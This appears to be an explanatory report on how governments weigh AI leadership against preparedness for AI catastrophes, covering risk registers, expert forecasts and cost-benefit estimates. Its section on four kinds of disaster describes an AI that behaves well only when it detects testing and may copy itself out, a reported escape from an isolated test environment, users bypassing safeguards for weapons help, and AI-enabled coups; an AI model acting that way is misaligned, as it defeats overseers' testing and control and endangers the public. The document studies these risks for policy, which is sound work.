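# How governments prepare for AI catastrophes while competing to lead in AI

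## Two aims of government policy on advanced AI

Governments have two aims in their policy on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They want their countries to lead in the technology because they expect it to bring economic growth, scientific discovery and military strength. They also want to be ready for disasters that AI might cause or help someone cause, such as a long power grid failure or a man-made pandemic. No AI catastrophe has happened, and experts disagree widely about how likely one is. The two aims compete for the same budgets and small pool of specialists, and a step towards one can help or hurt the other.

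### Frontier models and the companies that build them

Both aims centre on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering scientific questions and producing images. In late 2023, the British government defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", in a definition quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, also defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold for model size or computing power. Because the frontier moves, any list of worrying models that a government draws up will need updating.

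*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from over 30 countries, describes how developers make such a model. They first run enormous amounts of text, images and other data through a neural network, a web of simple processing units. Each time the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units. This stage takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The adjusted strengths, called weights, hold everything the model has learned, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Developers then train it further by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Many also connect it to a web browser, a memory and other tools, which turns it into an AI agent, a system that works towards a goal with little human supervision.

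Few organisations can pay the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to develop a leading system from scratch. Those that can include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Expertise is concentrated in a few firms partly because of this cost, and partly because companies guard their methods as trade secrets and use some models internally that outsiders never see. Governments that want to hire people with this knowledge must do so on public salaries. Britain has had some success through its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Narayan (2026), speaking as the country's AI minister in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, put its technical staff at over a hundred.

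*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a study from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that private AI companies lack both the national security expertise and the commercial incentive to manage risks to the country as a whole. The people who best understand the models mostly don't work for the organizations responsible for protecting the public.

### Four kinds of disaster

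Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes or enables harm on the scale of a severe pandemic or worse. Planners worry mainly about four ways this could happen.

In an AI-enabled cyberattack, criminals or a foreign state use AI to find weaknesses in software and to break in faster, or in more places at once, than human hackers could. A severe example would be a midwinter attack that disables several electricity companies, a hospital network and a benefits agency at once for weeks. Some of the capabilities this would require already exist. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. According to Byrne's transcript, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the British prime minister told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that the country's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted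 attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. However, reports can rise because victims have learned to look for AI, and a count of attacks does not measure damage. Defenders also use AI to find and repair flaws, and Bengio and colleagues leave open which side will gain more.

AI could help someone who wants to release a dangerous pathogen but lacks the knowledge to do it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a study of the American government's readiness, describes a scenario in which a company releases a model with safeguards, and some users bypass them and get the model's help with a weapon. A small group without state backing could then start an epidemic. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That is weaker than evidence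 that the models would help. An attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill, and Bengio and colleagues find it hard to judge how much those obstacles still limit attackers.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it. In a scenario by Wasil and colleagues, a company lets its newest model do much of its AI research. Each version helps to build a more capable successor, and progress becomes too fast for the staff to understand. The model can tell when the staff are testing it, so they cannot know whether its good behaviour is genuine, and they fear that it will soon be able to break out and copy itself to a distant data centre. The wish to lead contributes to the danger, because the staff carry on for fear that a less careful competitor will overtake them if they stop.

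How far off this is is disputed. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence up to late 2025, judged that AI systems at that time were not capable of causing a loss of control with no clear way back. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed what CNAS researchers called the first publicly known case of AI models escaping an isolated test environment and accessing the internet without authorisation. The scenario starts with this kind of event, although such an escape is far from a catastrophe. In Byrne's transcript, the prime minister quotes a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that AI may outpace people's ability to supervise it if development continues as it is. The institute called this judgement highly uncertain.

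The fourth disaster is a seizure of power, in which one person or a small group uses advanced AI to take over a state. *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that replacing soldiers and officials with AI removes a check on power. Even dictators need these people, and they can refuse orders. In one of the paper's scenarios, a country in a tense stand-off with a rival buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey him, and the developers train them to follow both him and the law without specifying which takes priority. He later gives an illegal order, and the robots carry it out. Such a takeover would require AI far more capable than any that existed when the paper was published.

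A coup differs from the other three because the culprit may be the government itself, or the company it relies on. That may be one reason it appears less often in lists of dangers. Wasil and colleagues do not include it among their three scenarios, and Qiao and colleagues do not name it when they define catastrophic risk.

### What a country can lead in

Capability leadership means being ahead of rival countries in the capability of AI models and in the chips, energy, talent and adoption behind them. A country's lead is the time a rival would need to match its present capabilities. There are several races, though politicians often speak of one, and a country can be ahead in one and behind in another.

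A country can lead in AI by having the best models, which is the kind of lead most people think of first, but it is also among the easier ones to erode. A developer can train a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Bengio and colleagues note that this can spread advanced capabilities even when the stronger model's owner keeps its weights secret. Distillation cannot push the frontier forward, since it needs a stronger model to copy. Computing power, meaning chips and the data centres and electricity to run them, is harder to copy. A country can have plenty of it without having a leading model, as when one with cheap energy hosts data centres for foreign firms.

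Adoption is how widely people, businesses and public services use AI. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses it in some countries, while the share probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A country that imports all its models could still gain more from them than the country that built them, if its firms and hospitals use them better. Military use is different again, because armed forces need systems that work under attack and that commanders trust, and a commercial model can be good without meeting either requirement.

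The last part is setting standards, which means shaping the tests and rules that other countries adopt. Britain trails the United States in models and computing power, but it set up its institute early. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten other countries that have since created similar bodies, often with British help. A minister who promises to lead in AI could mean any of these parts, and money spent on one may not advance the others. For example, a subsidy for data centres adds computing power but may do nothing for adoption.

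### Preparedness and how it differs from regulation

Preparedness is what a government does in advance so that it can prevent, detect, contain and recover from a disaster. Another scenario in Wasil and colleagues, in which a foreign state steals a powerful model's weights, illustrates these four phases.

Prevention here means securing the company's computers before the model becomes dangerous enough to be worth stealing. Detection means learning of a theft or attempted theft in time to act. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular government interviews with company staff, a hotline staffed by trained experts, and auditors who work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. Response covers who takes charge in the hours and days after the alarm, which agencies and companies they call, and what they have the authority to order. Wasil and colleagues want written response plans,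 agreed triggers for activating them, and regular drills. Recovery means restoring whatever the thieves damage and finding out what went wrong so that it does not happen again.

How much each phase matters depends on the disaster. Nobody can recall a model's weights once a rival has a copy, so prevention matters a great deal there. In a cyberattack on hospitals, backups and staff who have rehearsed for one may save more lives than trying to stop every intruder.

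Few countries have all four phases in place. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found that most were fairly well supplied with institutions. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and emergency response was another clear gap. The assessment did not count secret plans, so some governments may be better prepared than it suggests.

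Regulation, unlike preparedness, sets rules that people and companies must follow. In AI, the disputed rules are those that restrict what developers may build or release. A government can do much to prepare without such rules, including stockpiling vaccines, hardening hospital networks, hiring experts and running rehearsals. It can also ask companies for help, as President Donald Trump did in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. The order invites developers to give the government early access to new models and, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out, expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. Rules also need capable staff to enforce them. Narayan drew this lesson from Britain in the 1830s, when laws to protect children in factories achieved little until Parliament created inspectors.

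Preparing for AI catastrophes is hardest to separate from restricting developers when it comes to detection, because the first signs of trouble will often appear inside a private company. Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress that the AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. CNAS wants to avoid burdensome regulation, but it still recommends that Washington draw up a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary measures fail. A government can prepare without restricting developers, but it may struggle to prepare well without some power to find out what they are doing.

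### From Bletchley to 2026, and the question that remains

The weight governments give each aim has shifted since 2023. In November of that year, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and governments, including the United States, China and the European Union, signed a declaration that frontier AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", as reported in ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*. A smaller group of leaders and ten technology companies then backed joint testing of the next generation of models, according to the UK government's summit statement (2023). By the Paris summit of February 2025, the emphasis had moved to innovation. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned there that too much restriction would paralyse a promising technology, and in July the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan built around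 private companies and American leadership. Safety remained part of policy, and CNAS credits the plan with first steps towards preparedness. In 2026 security concerns became prominent again. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) presents the June order as an attempt to balance fears of catastrophic cyberattacks with support for innovation. In November the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Andy Burnham would seek international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI.

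These swings reflect the practical question of how a government should divide money, expert staff, legal power and development speed between leading in AI and preparing for an AI disaster that may never come.

Money is the easiest of the four to divide. Burnham's government, for instance, put a further £500 million into testing frontier models, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, and could have spent it on data centres instead. Expert staff are harder to find because training them takes years, and an engineer testing models for danger cannot build better ones at the same time. Governments can use legal power to demand information from a company or order it to switch a model off. They can also use it to speed construction, for example by waiving planning rules for a power station, but Parliament or Congress has limited time for either. Development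 speed is the most contested. Each week that a developer holds a model back for testing gives officials time to find and fix weaknesses, but also gives competitors time to catch up. Washington Technology reports that earlier drafts of Trump's order requested 90 days of access before release, compared with 30 in the version he signed.

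## Estimating the chance of a disaster that has never happened

Governments usually decide which disasters to prepare for by ranking them in a risk register. Officials list the events that could seriously harm the country and score each one for its likelihood and the damage it would do. This scoring is based on expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would cause. A flood with a 10% chance of causing £1 billion of damage has an expected loss of £100 million, the same as an accident with a 1% chance of causing £10 billion. Officials can work out the probability of a flood from decades of river measurements, but they have no past AI catastrophes to count.

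### How Britain scores its risks

Britain keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it, the National Risk Register. *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a House of Lords committee report from December 2021, describes how the scoring worked at the time. For each risk, the responsible department wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one. It scored the scenario's likelihood and impact separately from one to five, and each extra point meant a tenfold increase.

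The July 2026 edition keeps the five-point scales but has narrower likelihood bands. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the lowest band is anything under 0.2% and the highest anything over 25%. The register contains 95 risks. A new pandemic scores four for likelihood (between 5% and 25%) and five for impact. Common scales let officials compare a heatwave with a terrorist attack.

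*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that a register like this leaves out new kinds of AI risk by design, and that governments should plan by capability instead. It reports that the assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and risks with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. The official documents support part of this.

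The two-year rule was in force when the Lords committee reported. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee, "If you take a two year outlook, you get the wrong answer," according to a peer who quoted him in the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023). In the same debate, the astronomer Lord Rees argued that engineered pandemics and massive cyberattacks may become more likely every year, so a two-year figure is a poor guide to dangers that planners should be considering perhaps 20 years ahead. Later that year the government lengthened the period to five years for accidents and natural hazards but kept two years for deliberate attacks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. The 2026 guide keeps the same periods, on the grounds that malicious threats change faster. The rule that Mengesha and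 colleagues describe therefore now applies only to attacks. An AI system that escaped its operators' control without anyone intending it would presumably fall under the five-year rule.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published an extract from an earlier edition's guidance that contains the likelihood floor. An attack can qualify without meeting the floor if there is credible evidence that someone intends to carry it out and is able to, and that the country is vulnerable. Risks that do not qualify go on a list for later review. The floor does not appear in the 2026 guide, so the government may have dropped it.

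Two other practices probably do more to keep AI catastrophes off the list. One is the demand for evidence. The same extract lets officials set a risk aside when there is too little evidence to assess it, as is usual for a danger that has never occurred. After twelve interviews with civil servants, Sam Hilton concluded in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* to the Lords committee that the assessment did not sufficiently explore risks whose likelihood is difficult to estimate.

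The other is the split between acute and chronic risks. The Cabinet Office (2023) narrowed the register to discrete events that may need an emergency response, to make it easier for emergency planners to use. Slow-moving dangers went into a separate document, the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 of them, including the use and capability of AI. In February 2026, Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026, *Artificial Intelligence*) answered a parliamentary question about adding loss-of-control scenarios by pointing out that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. The 2026 guide defines chronic risks as long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. A model that escaped over a weekend would not fit that definition, although job losses or deepfakes would.

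Some AI dangers do enter the register indirectly, because departments must show how chronic risks make acute ones worse. The guide gives the example of AI making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. The government can also argue that it plans for consequences, whatever their cause, which works well for power cuts and pandemics. Hospitals need backup generators in a blackout whether a storm, a hacker or an AI system caused it. The argument is weaker for loss of control, because officials would need to find a running model and shut it down, and plans for storms would not prepare them to do that. The additions the guide describes for 2026 include a cyberattack on data infrastructure and a failure of digital systems, but not a loss of control.

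### Why the worst case can matter more than all the others

The register's scenarios also exclude what the guide calls "highly unlikely extremes". For many risks this does little harm. No adult is ten times as tall as the average, so someone who ignored the very tallest people would still get the average height about right. But financial losses from disasters can have a fat tail, meaning that extreme events are likely enough to largely determine the average.

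Suppose a country suffers disasters of four sizes, and each size costs ten times as much as the one before but is only five times as rare.

| Cost of one disaster | How often it happens | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| £1 billion | Every year | £1 billion |
| £10 billion | Every 5 years | £2 billion |
| £100 billion | Every 25 years | £4 billion |
| £1 trillion | Every 125 years | £8 billion |

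The three smaller sizes together cost £7 billion a year, or £700 billion in a century. A single disaster of the largest size costs more than that. Disasters of that size account for over half of the true average of £15 billion a year, yet there is a 45% chance that a whole century passes without one. Officials working from the records of such a century would estimate the average at £7 billion. If the country could also suffer a £10 trillion disaster every 625 years, the true average would double again, to £31 billion, so in a pattern like this the estimate depends mostly on the largest size of disaster it includes.

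Nobody knows whether losses from AI would follow such a pattern. It is plausible, because a fault in widely used software can affect many organisations at once, as happened in the global IT outage of July 2024. Economies that relied on a handful of frontier models would be exposed in the same way.

### The dismal theorem and its critics

The economist Martin Weitzman took this problem to its limit in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He considered how much people today should give up to provide one extra unit of consumption in an uncertain future. Under certain assumptions, he showed, the answer is infinite. He called this the dismal theorem:

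E[M] = β × E[1 / C^η] = ∞

M is the amount worth giving up now, and E means the average over all possible futures. C is future consumption as a multiple of today's, and β is a discount for having to wait. The exponent η measures how quickly an extra unit gains value as people become poorer. If η is 2, people living on a tenth of today's consumption value an extra unit 100 times as much as people do now, and people living on a hundredth value it 10,000 times as much. The average is finite only if such futures become unlikely fast enough. If each further tenfold fall in consumption is a fiftieth as likely as the one before, it adds twice as much to the average, so the average is infinite.

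Weitzman argued that the tail will be this fat when people have to estimate the spread of outcomes from limited data. They have never observed extreme warming, so they cannot rule out that the true spread is much wider than it looks, and that doubt alone raises the probability they should assign to extreme outcomes. He did not take the infinity literally. An analyst must cap how bad outcomes can get in practice, but he pointed out that the result depends heavily on the cap chosen.

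The economist William Nordhaus accepted the mathematics but thought it applied only in special conditions. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), he objected to the assumption that an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. This implies that society would pay almost anything to remove even a minute chance of total ruin, yet people still travel by car and governments spend only modest sums on watching for asteroids. Nordhaus also stressed that people can learn about the climate and change course before the worst happens. That objection is weaker for a cyberattack or a loss of control over AI, which might leave hours rather than decades to respond.

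In *What's Wrong with Infinity* (2009), John Horowitz and Andreas Lange found a different weakness in the theorem. It puts an infinite value on the first small amount of guaranteed future consumption. Once people have stored that amount, consumption can no longer fall to zero, and any more they store has only a finite value. Robert Pindyck showed in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that if the value of an extra unit of consumption has an upper limit, a thin tail can justify as much spending as a fat one. A government therefore cannot decide how much to spend just by establishing that a risk has a fat tail.

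These objections rule out the infinite result, so the theorem does not require governments to spend without limit. But the estimate still depends most on the part of the distribution with the least data. Because there is no record of AI catastrophes to fill that gap, governments have turned to the opinions of forecasters.

### What forecasters have said

The best-known early attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 and reported in 2023. The participants were 80 experts on various catastrophic risks and 89 superforecasters, people who had predicted world events with unusual accuracy. Over several months they made forecasts, worked in teams and tried to persuade one another, but the two groups' views converged little. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median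 AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause one by 2100, and the median superforecaster about 2%. For human extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%.

To find out why, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Josh Rosenberg and colleagues, reports that at the end the median worried participant still gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the median sceptic gave 0.12%. Both sides had heard the same arguments by then, so ignorance of each other's case cannot explain much of the gap.

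A second follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), checked the forecasts whose deadlines had passed. Experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%, but AI systems reached it in July 2025. This is a weak reason to trust the low estimates of danger less, because someone who underestimates how quickly AI improves can still be right that it will not kill people. The study found no clear link between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their views of the long-term risk.

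*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent exercise. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds. The exercise covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only the areas they knew. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each was over the following five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or the global collapse of democracy.

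The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies took no additional measures. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. Both fell to 12% when the experts assumed that governments and companies would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the danger, and no risk fell below 5%.

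These numbers are far higher than the tournament's, and much of the difference comes from the definitions. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so the tournament's threshold for deaths was 800 times higher. A $100 billion loss would be serious but far smaller than the cost of a severe pandemic. These numbers are also averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the tournament's are medians. If nine people say 1% and one says 91%, the average is 10% and the median is 1%.

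Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers. Only 20% of the 826 experts they invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. They describe the results as a summary of expert belief, and warn against combining the 10% estimates for 18 risks into a chance that at least one disaster happens, because the risks are likely to be correlated.

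Governments can still learn from the surveys which dangers informed people worry about most, and how much they think ordinary precautions would help. The surveys also show that AI belongs in a national risk assessment, even on sceptical assumptions. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates for 2030 that range from 0.01% to 0.35%. Over about eight years, the lowest estimate works out to slightly more than 1 in 100,000 a year, just above the old British floor. Their own panel's estimate of 21.5% over five years is equivalent to nearly 5% a year, thousands of times the floor. A government cannot tell from the surveys which estimate is right. An insurer can check a flood model against last winter's claims, but nobody can check a forecast of an AI catastrophe in a comparable way until one happens or many years pass without one.

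### Whether "rare" is the right word

Officials often class AI catastrophes as low-probability, high-impact events, but some people close to the technology disagree that the probability is low. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's report *'Sock puppets'*. A month earlier, the Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that many industry insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months. Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were working through what would follow. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI told Curi that it runs such exercises to prepare for a variety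 of circumstances and does not treat the scenarios as inevitable.

The insiders' forecast is vague. Curi does not name them or say how many there were, and the report gives no probability or damage threshold for the "major event". The forecast is also much milder than Christiano's. A week without banking would be a disaster but not a takeover, and it might not count as catastrophic in the tournament or even in the Delphi study. The forecast does have a deadline, October 2027, after which anyone can check it.

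Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, argues that Americans have heard such warnings before. He writes that for thirty years officials, consultants and security companies have staged imaginary cyber disasters, and journalists have treated the scenarios as evidence of the threat. In 1996 the research organisation RAND published an exercise in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Lawson notes that when the United States went to war with Iran in 2026, cyberattacks were Iran's least effective response. He accepts that planning for emergencies is worthwhile, but objects that companies also use such stories as marketing, in this case to members of Congress. Curi reports that the planning focuses mainly on educating Congress and that executives want to shape the laws that would follow a catastrophe, which partly supports Lawson's objection.

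A forecaster with a motive can still be right, though, and a company that predicts a disaster involving its own product also invites regulation. The record of failed warnings is better evidence, though limited. If the chance of a cyber catastrophe had been 50% a year, thirty years without one would have been almost impossible. At 10% a year, this would have happened about 4% of the time, and at 3% a year, about 40% of the time. The quiet years are therefore strong evidence against claims that a catastrophe was imminent, but they are compatible with a risk of a few per cent a year, which would be high by the standards of a national register. The calculation also assumes that the danger stays constant. If AI has made attackers much stronger since about 2025, the earlier years are a poor guide, and if it has helped defenders more, estimates based on those years will be too high.

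"Unprecedented" is a more accurate description of AI catastrophes than "rare", which implies low odds. None has happened so far, but that is consistent with either a negligible danger or one that has only recently become possible.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Another objection concerns how people use such estimates. If the harm is large enough, multiplying it by almost any probability gives a huge expected loss. Suppose a campaigner seeks funding for a project with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving ten thousand trillion future lives. The expected benefit is 10,000 lives, more than most public spending can offer, yet no evidence could show that the chance is one in a trillion rather than a million times smaller. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky that Nick Bostrom developed in 2009. In Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger persuades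 the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward. A government that reasoned this way could justify anything, including banning AI research because AI might destroy humanity, or racing ahead with it because AI might prevent extinction from another cause.

The usual reply is that the estimates in dispute are not tiny. The tournament's superforecasters, its more sceptical group, put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at about 1 in 260. In *Written evidence (RSK0033)* to the Lords committee, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at very roughly one in six, though that includes risks other than AI. The case also does not depend on counting unborn generations. A 2% chance of 800 million deaths is an expected loss of 16 million people, all of them alive at the time.

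This reply answers the charge that worry about AI rests on vanishingly small odds. It works less well as a defence of any particular measure, whose value depends on how much it would reduce the danger. A new emergency office might lower the chance of catastrophe by one in a thousand, by one in a billion or not at all, and no survey has measured that. An advocate who multiplies a guess at the reduction by 800 million deaths is again using a probability that nobody can check. The problem is smaller for measures that also help in disasters that have happened before. A hospital that can keep treating patients when its computers fail will save lives in an ordinary ransomware attack, and officials can estimate how many from past attacks.

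## How much a government should pay to avert a catastrophe

Governments use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to rebuild a dangerous road junction. Officials put a monetary value on small reductions in the risk of death and compare it with the cost of the work. They can do the same for measures against catastrophes if they can estimate how much each measure would reduce the risk.

### The value of a statistical life

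Economists base the value of a statistical life on what people will pay to be slightly safer. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death among them. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million, though nobody in the group has agreed to die for that sum.

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, describes how researchers estimate the value of a statistical life. Some ask people what they would pay to lower their risk of death. Others look at behaviour, such as how much people spend on smoke alarms or how much extra employers must pay for dangerous work. American agencies rely mainly on wages. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*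 (2021) now gives a value of $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because prices and incomes have risen.

Whether to use such a figure is a political choice. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency decided in January 2026 to stop putting a money value on health when it sets air pollution limits. The agency will still count the costs to industry.

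### A worked example

Suppose a catastrophe would kill 10% of 340 million Americans, or 34 million people, and a government programme would cut the chance of it happening by 0.1 percentage points. On average, the programme would save 34,000 lives. At $10 million per life, that benefit is worth $340 billion, a little over 1% of a year's national output.

The programme cuts every American's chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, which is about the change that researchers usually study, so the huge total doesn't come from an unusually small probability. That reduction is worth $1,000 to each person. The method fails for much larger changes. Valuing all 340 million lives at $10 million each gives $3,400 trillion, which is more than a hundred times what the country produces in a year and more than anyone can pay.

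Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Change to the example | Value of the programme |
|---|---|
| No change | $340 billion |
| A life is worth $5 million | $170 billion |
| A life is worth $14.2 million | $483 billion |
| The event would kill 1% of the population | $34 billion |
| The programme cuts the chance by 0.01 percentage points | $34 billion |
| The programme cuts the chance by one in a million | $340 million |
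| The benefit comes in ten years, discounted at 3% a year | $253 billion |
| The benefit comes in ten years, discounted at 7% a year | $173 billion |

The last two rows reflect discounting, which means giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. Agencies discount because people prefer benefits sooner and because the money could earn a return in the meantime. The choice of rate changes the answer by less than half over ten years, but by far more over a century. At 3% a year, a life saved a century from now counts for about a twentieth of one saved today, and at 7% for about a thousandth.

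Reasonable people might disagree by a factor of two or three about the value of a life, but by a factor of thousands about what the programme would achieve. Officials can partly avoid this problem by first calculating how much the programme would have to achieve to justify its cost. In this example, a $10 billion programme is worth the money if it cuts the chance of the event by at least 1 in 34,000. Officials can then ask engineers and scientists whether a cut of that size is believable, which is easier than asking them for an exact figure.

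The calculation also assumes that a one-in-a-thousand chance of 34 million deaths is no worse than 34,000 separate road deaths. Many people would disagree, since a country that lost a tenth of its population at once might also lose its hospitals, food supply and government. If they are right, $340 billion is too low.

### A case that does not depend on future generations

Some philosophers argue for preventing catastrophes on the grounds that extinction would keep an enormous number of future people from ever living. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government can't base its policy on this argument, because it would require crushing taxes today for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and voters would remove a government that imposed them. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on prevention than the United States does.

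In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the chance of one at about 1.85% per decade. They propose a ten-year package of measures, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. The package would cost less than $400 billion, and they expect it to cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

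If such a catastrophe happened, each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying. The package would therefore save 181,500 American lives on average. At a deliberately low $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting that at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. Under assumptions Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, including a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

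The weakest step is the estimate that the package would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. They defend it by asking readers to imagine many versions of the world that fit the present evidence, and to judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They have no measurement to support that judgement. On their cautious figures, the package does not pay for itself if the true cut is below about 0.06 points.

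The evidence is firmer for the biological measures, which take most of the money. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so the measures could be worth buying even if nothing worse ever happens. AI has no such record, but the AI part of the package costs at most $10 billion. On the same cautious figures, it needs to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by only 1 in 65,000 to justify its cost. Ord's estimate implies a chance of about 1% per decade from AI, so the research would have to remove less than a five-hundredth of the danger. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 10,000, near the lowest of the forecasts for 2030, would have to believe that the research removes about 15% of the danger. Even a sceptic might accept that, though it is much less obvious.

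A programme can pass this test and still be a poor use of money if the same sum would save more lives elsewhere. Health economists often set a limit on how much to spend for one extra year of life in good health. Shulman and Thornley calculate that at $100,000 a year, the package is worth $412 billion, barely more than it costs. At $50,000, an older American benchmark that they consider outdated, the package would be worth half that, less than it costs, though they think many of the individual measures would still pass. A finance ministry with cheap ways to save lives in hospitals would have good reason to start with those measures and leave the rest.

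### How large the budget should be

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) tries to estimate the best budget, starting from what Americans gave up during Covid-19. The disease carried a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, and people's efforts to avoid it cost the country nearly 4% of its output. Many experts think the danger from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so Jones suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. He acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. Much of the loss also came from individuals staying at home to protect themselves, an option they would not have against extinction.

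His second argument uses the value of a life. If someone's life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to them, which is more than a year's output per person. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that is roughly 5–10% of income a year. That is the most it would be worth paying for a measure that removed the danger completely.

To allow for measures that work less well, Jones built a model in which people divide their income between consumption and safety. After a number of years, humanity either becomes extinct or survives, and money spent on safety improves its chances. People should go on spending until the last dollar does as much good in safety as it would in consumption. At that point

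s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of income that goes to safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is a multiple of a year's consumption, about 180 for the average American. Jones's cautious figures are 0.01 for effectiveness and 1% for the risk. Multiplying these by 180 gives 0.018, or about 1.8% of income.

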